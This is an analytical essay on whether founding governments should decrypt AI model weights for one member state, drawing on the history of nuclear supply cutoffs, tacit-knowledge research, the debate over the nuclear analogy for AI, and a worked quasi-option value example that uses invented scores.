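Founders who have decrypted a model for one member can still withhold other things from that member, such as later models, repairs and chips. Nuclear suppliers were often in the same position after sharing know-how. The table compares their cases with two from AI.

| Recipient | Services and supplies | Materials | Equipment and plants | Knowledge | What the recipient did next |
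|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moscow withdrew its experts and deliveries | Promised hexafluoride never came | Reactor and unfinished enrichment plant stayed | Some documents left, trained staff stayed | Finished the plant and tested a bomb |
| South Vietnam | American supply ended | Fuel left, some plutonium stayed by mistake | Reactor stayed | Some staff may have emigrated | New government restarted the reactor with Soviet help |
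| India | Canada ended cooperation, France replaced American fuel | Heavy water stayed | CIRUS and reprocessing plant stayed | Stayed | Finished its power reactors and built Dhruva |
| South Africa | American reactor fuel stopped | A little uranium went back in 2011 | Reactor stayed | Stayed | Made its own fuel and six bombs, later dismantled the bombs |
| Iran | American reactor fuel stopped | Not recovered | Reactor stayed | Mostly stayed, some graduates emigrated | Bought Argentine fuel, later enriched its own |
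| Taiwan | Washington threatened to stop fuel | Washington demanded its plutonium back | Research reactor shut in 1988 | Stayed | Gave way, tried again, gave way again |
| Users of Fable 5 | Access ended overnight | None | None | Answers stayed | Got the model back within three weeks |
| Users of VibeVoice | Microsoft stopped maintenance | None | None | Weights stayed | Reposted and maintained the model |

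Suppliers could stop services quickly, but most recipients found a substitute within about ten years. Materials came back only when someone collected them and the holder cooperated. No supplier took back a plant or recovered the knowledge people had gained. Taiwan is the only case where pressure closed a reactor, and it relied on the United States for defence as well as fuel.

These cases are not a representative sample. Most countries that received research reactors never built a bomb, and many returned their highly enriched fuel without dispute. The table is better evidence of what suppliers can take back than of what recipients usually do.

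### Ready to run, but soon outdated

China already had most of an enrichment plant when the last Soviet experts left, but it still needed more than three years of practice, repairs and manufacturing to produce weapons-grade uranium. A state that receives readable weights and has suitable computers could run the model the same day. A supplier that regretted sharing weights might therefore have hours to act, rather than the years that nuclear suppliers often had.

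Running a model still takes chips, power and staff, but one copy needs little. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold a two-terabyte model, and a few more can hold the text it is processing. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, they would draw about as much power as four or five electric ovens. Serving a country would take far more chips. If ten could serve 500 people at once, a million simultaneous users would need 20,000.

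Refusing to sell chips to a recipient that misbehaves would therefore do the most damage to ordinary uses, such as those in schools, hospitals and offices. A small team looking for flaws in a rival's software might need to run only a few copies of the model. Canada's cutoff similarly hurt India's electricity programme much more than its explosives programme.

Weights also lose value as better models appear. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. An old bomb design keeps its value much longer. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well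 it performs.

Whether this ageing makes decryption safer depends on what the founders fear. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between the best model at any given time and a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. If founders fear losing their lead, they can expect the problem to shrink as they build better models. But the old model will remain just as useful to attackers, so the danger of attacks falls only when potential victims improve their defences. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time they have to do this before a capability becomes widely available.

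### Can weapons knowledge disappear?

Nuclear know-how can decay too, though for a different reason. MacKenzie (1996), in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, disputes the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their argument contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it "in written documents or computer files".

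Explicit knowledge that is stored in many places would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills fade without practice and are lost when the people who have them die. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, later designers would have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the work.

Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The physics had been well understood from the start, but the engineering was much harder than the physicists expected.

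MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs only approximated a real explosion, and that they relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. Many had a motive to stress this because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, but the few who favoured a ban did not deny it. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen in their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

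Attempts to copy a bomb also support the argument. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took five years and ended up with a different design. American officials said that Pakistan received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

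Most of these countries were also building an industry to produce plutonium or uranium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Soviet weapon designers lectured in Beijing in 1958, contrary to his claim that Chinese designers had no contact with anyone who had hands-on experience of a successful programme. This makes China a weaker example of a country that had to reinvent the bomb from documents.

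Iraq is a better example. Before the 1991 Gulf War it bought specialised furnaces, presses and measuring equipment from Western companies, and it had plenty of published research and computing power. It still had no bomb after about fifteen years of work. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie also blames a shortage of skilled people. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds another requirement, an institution that can manage a large construction project, which no supplier can provide.

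MacKenzie allows that lost knowledge could be regained. A later government would know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not, and could recruit people from nuclear power or conventional explosives. It might also settle for a crude weapon. He expects the loss of tacit knowledge to slow a country down and give others time to notice.

### What this implies for a file

Model weights are explicit knowledge by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, but much of what training puts into them resembles tacit knowledge. A model may write good software even though no one, including its developers, can write down the rules it follows. An apprentice needs years beside an expert to acquire that sort of skill, whereas a model's skill can be transferred to a second computer by copying the file.

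So the difficulties that slowed the Soviet and British copies would hardly slow a state with decrypted weights. The file also won't decay from lack of use. A government could store it for fifty years and run it again, as long as someone had kept or could recreate compatible software.

Weights do not contain the know-how for building the next model, such as which training methods failed, how the developer chose its data, and how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together. A recipient could retrain the model for new tasks and still be unable to build a successor, much as China may have received working enrichment machines without learning to make the barriers inside them. Founders who decide to decrypt can still keep their training methods secret and their engineers at home.

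But this protection weakens as models improve. Fuchs's diagram could not help Soviet engineers when a casting cracked, whereas a model that is good at AI research could help its new owners train a better one. The founders should therefore test for that ability before they decrypt, rather than assume that a recipient without experienced staff will stay behind.

### For and against the nuclear analogy

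Researchers disagree about how far nuclear history can guide AI policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Supporters of the comparison point out that both technologies have civil and military uses and could do enormous harm. Even they accept large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than institutions do, and governments do not share a view of its danger as they did with nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases its analogy on the irreversible risks that both technologies carry.

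Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings. She cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A rule that let only the United States veto decryption would invite the same complaint from the other founders.

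Critics say the nuclear system works because its materials are scarce. AI Frontiers describes that system as an export cartel, which works only if buyers can't get the goods elsewhere. AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, since a few companies dominate their supply. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of them into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own.

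Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling until the traces in the soil of a large garden were enough. Inspectors would have to watch every landowner, and they would still fail. She thinks long-term controls on AI misuse would fail too, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls so fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

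Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). A supplier can therefore sell a reactor and withhold the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Founders cannot decrypt a model for civilian use only, because the recipient can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

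These are good arguments against trying to keep AI from the whole world indefinitely. They are less relevant to a group of governments deciding whether to give one member a copy this year or next. Toner favours short delays that give defenders time to prepare, and she does not apply her argument to the most advanced models or to the risk that people lose control of AI.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes another objection from an essay by the nuclear analysts Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a general capability to the public. Decrypting a model for one government is closer to selling a reactor, because the supplier knows the buyer and can set terms, but a leak would immediately end that similarity. Gibbons still finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning about giving one person too much power. An American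 president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model. Threshold decryption directly addresses this worry because no leader can use the key alone.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) thinks the nuclear experience is most useful for checking whether states keep their agreements, and that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. For weights, though, the technical obstacle is worse than any that nuclear inspectors faced. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring what remains in a store, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so even a perfect inventory of the founders' authorised copies would not reveal an extra one. Inspectors would have to count chips instead, and a state could hide the chips needed to run one copy far more easily than those needed to train a new model.

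In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The founders could apply this to decryption by requiring a member to show that it can guard a model before receiving one.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why it can be better to postpone an irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing it brings a known benefit, but the forest might turn out to contain valuable genetic information, which the owner could no longer use after clearing it. An owner who waits may learn whether the information is there and can still clear the forest later.

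The extra expected benefit from keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. It depends on the future being uncertain, the step being irreversible, and the decision-maker learning something by waiting, but not on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates quasi-option value to later work on how companies decide when to make investments they cannot recover.

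Suppose the founders are deciding whether to decrypt a model for one member. The scores in this example are invented and measure the net benefit to all the founders together. If the founders decrypt now, they gain 10 in the first year. After that, with probability 0.7, the member uses the model well and the founders gain another 40. With probability 0.3, things go badly, perhaps through a leak or an attack on a partner, and they lose 80. If they wait a year, they give up the first 10 but learn which outcome to expect before deciding.

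| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never decrypt | 0 | 0 |
| Decrypt now | 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 80 | 14 |
| Wait, then decrypt only if it is safe | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 | 28 |

Decrypting now is worth 14 and never decrypting is worth zero, so a comparison of only those two options would favour decrypting now. Waiting is worth twice as much as decrypting now. By waiting, the founders give up the first year's benefit of 10 but avoid an expected loss of 24, so the quasi-option value is 14. With a possible loss of 80, waiting would still be better if the chance of a bad outcome was above 12.5%.

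The example assumes that a year of waiting settles the question. Suppose instead that the founders get evidence that is right with probability a, whichever case holds, and decrypt only if it is favourable. Waiting is then worth 28a − 24(1 − a). This exceeds 14 only if a is above about 73%, so evidence that is right two times out of three would not justify the delay.

### When waiting costs more, or recall works

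Waiting can also do harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science may let irreversible damage build up. Similarly, a member that waits to decrypt its own copy of a model depends on hosted access, which the host may cut off. If a cutoff would do 50 units of harm and has probability q during the year, waiting is worth 28 − 50q, which is better than decrypting now only if q is below 28%.

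That calculation assumes the founders can still decrypt after the cutoff. If the host also blocked decryption permanently, the founders would lose the later gain. Waiting would then be worth 28(1 − q) − 50q, and the limit would fall to about 18%.

Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A new forest can grow where an old one stood, though it will not be the same. Suppose a later recall could undo a fraction r of the loss from a bad decryption. Decrypting now would then be worth 14 + 24r, compared with 28 for waiting, so the two options would be equal when r is about 58%.

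If both the original cutoff and the recall are possible, waiting is better as long as 50q + 24r is less than 14. With a 10% risk of a cutoff (q = 0.1), waiting is no longer better once recall can undo 37.5% of the damage (r = 0.375).

### Which numbers history can supply

The nuclear cases are most useful for estimating r. No supplier in these cases recovered its know-how, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of an ordinary file, so recall itself should count for almost nothing in the estimate. The founders could still reduce the damage by withholding chips, repairing the weaknesses that the model exploits, or building better models for defence. Whether these measures together would undo 58% of the loss is a guess, and they would probably achieve least against a secret attack that needed only one copy.

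The yearly risk of a cutoff is hard to estimate from past cases. India, South Africa and Iran all had trouble with American fuel supplies, and Fable 5's foreign users lost access overnight, but an estimate would also require counting the supply arrangements that continued undisturbed. The figure of 50 for the harm from a cutoff is just as uncertain. Losing Fable 5 for less than three weeks did little lasting harm, but a country that ran its hospitals or air defences on a hosted model could suffer badly within hours of losing it.

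The founders can also lower this risk by hosting the model in several countries, so that no single government could switch it off everywhere. This wouldn't require giving any member a decrypted copy to keep. Each extra site would be another place where a thief might steal decrypted weights from a computer's memory, but the founders could guard and inspect a few shared sites more easily than a member's private copy.

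Nuclear statistics do not support the 0.3 chance of a bad outcome. Four of Kroenig's twelve recipients of sensitive help eventually got the bomb, and that share is close to 0.3 only by coincidence. Getting a bomb is a different outcome from misusing or leaking a model, and suppliers did not choose those twelve countries at random.

The values of 10, 40 and 80 are also guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the possible loss were 30 instead of 80, decrypting now would be worth 29 and waiting 28. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The founders may likewise learn more from estimating the damage a leaked model could do than from refining the option calculation.

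How much the founders would learn by waiting depends on what they are unsure about. They can test a model's ability to attack computer networks within a year, and strengthen the networks if it proves dangerous. A recipient's intentions are harder to test. Taiwan's assurances in 1976 proved unreliable, and Khrushchev's political reason for helping China lasted only about a year. If the founders mainly doubt what a future government will do with the weights, they may learn little by waiting a year.
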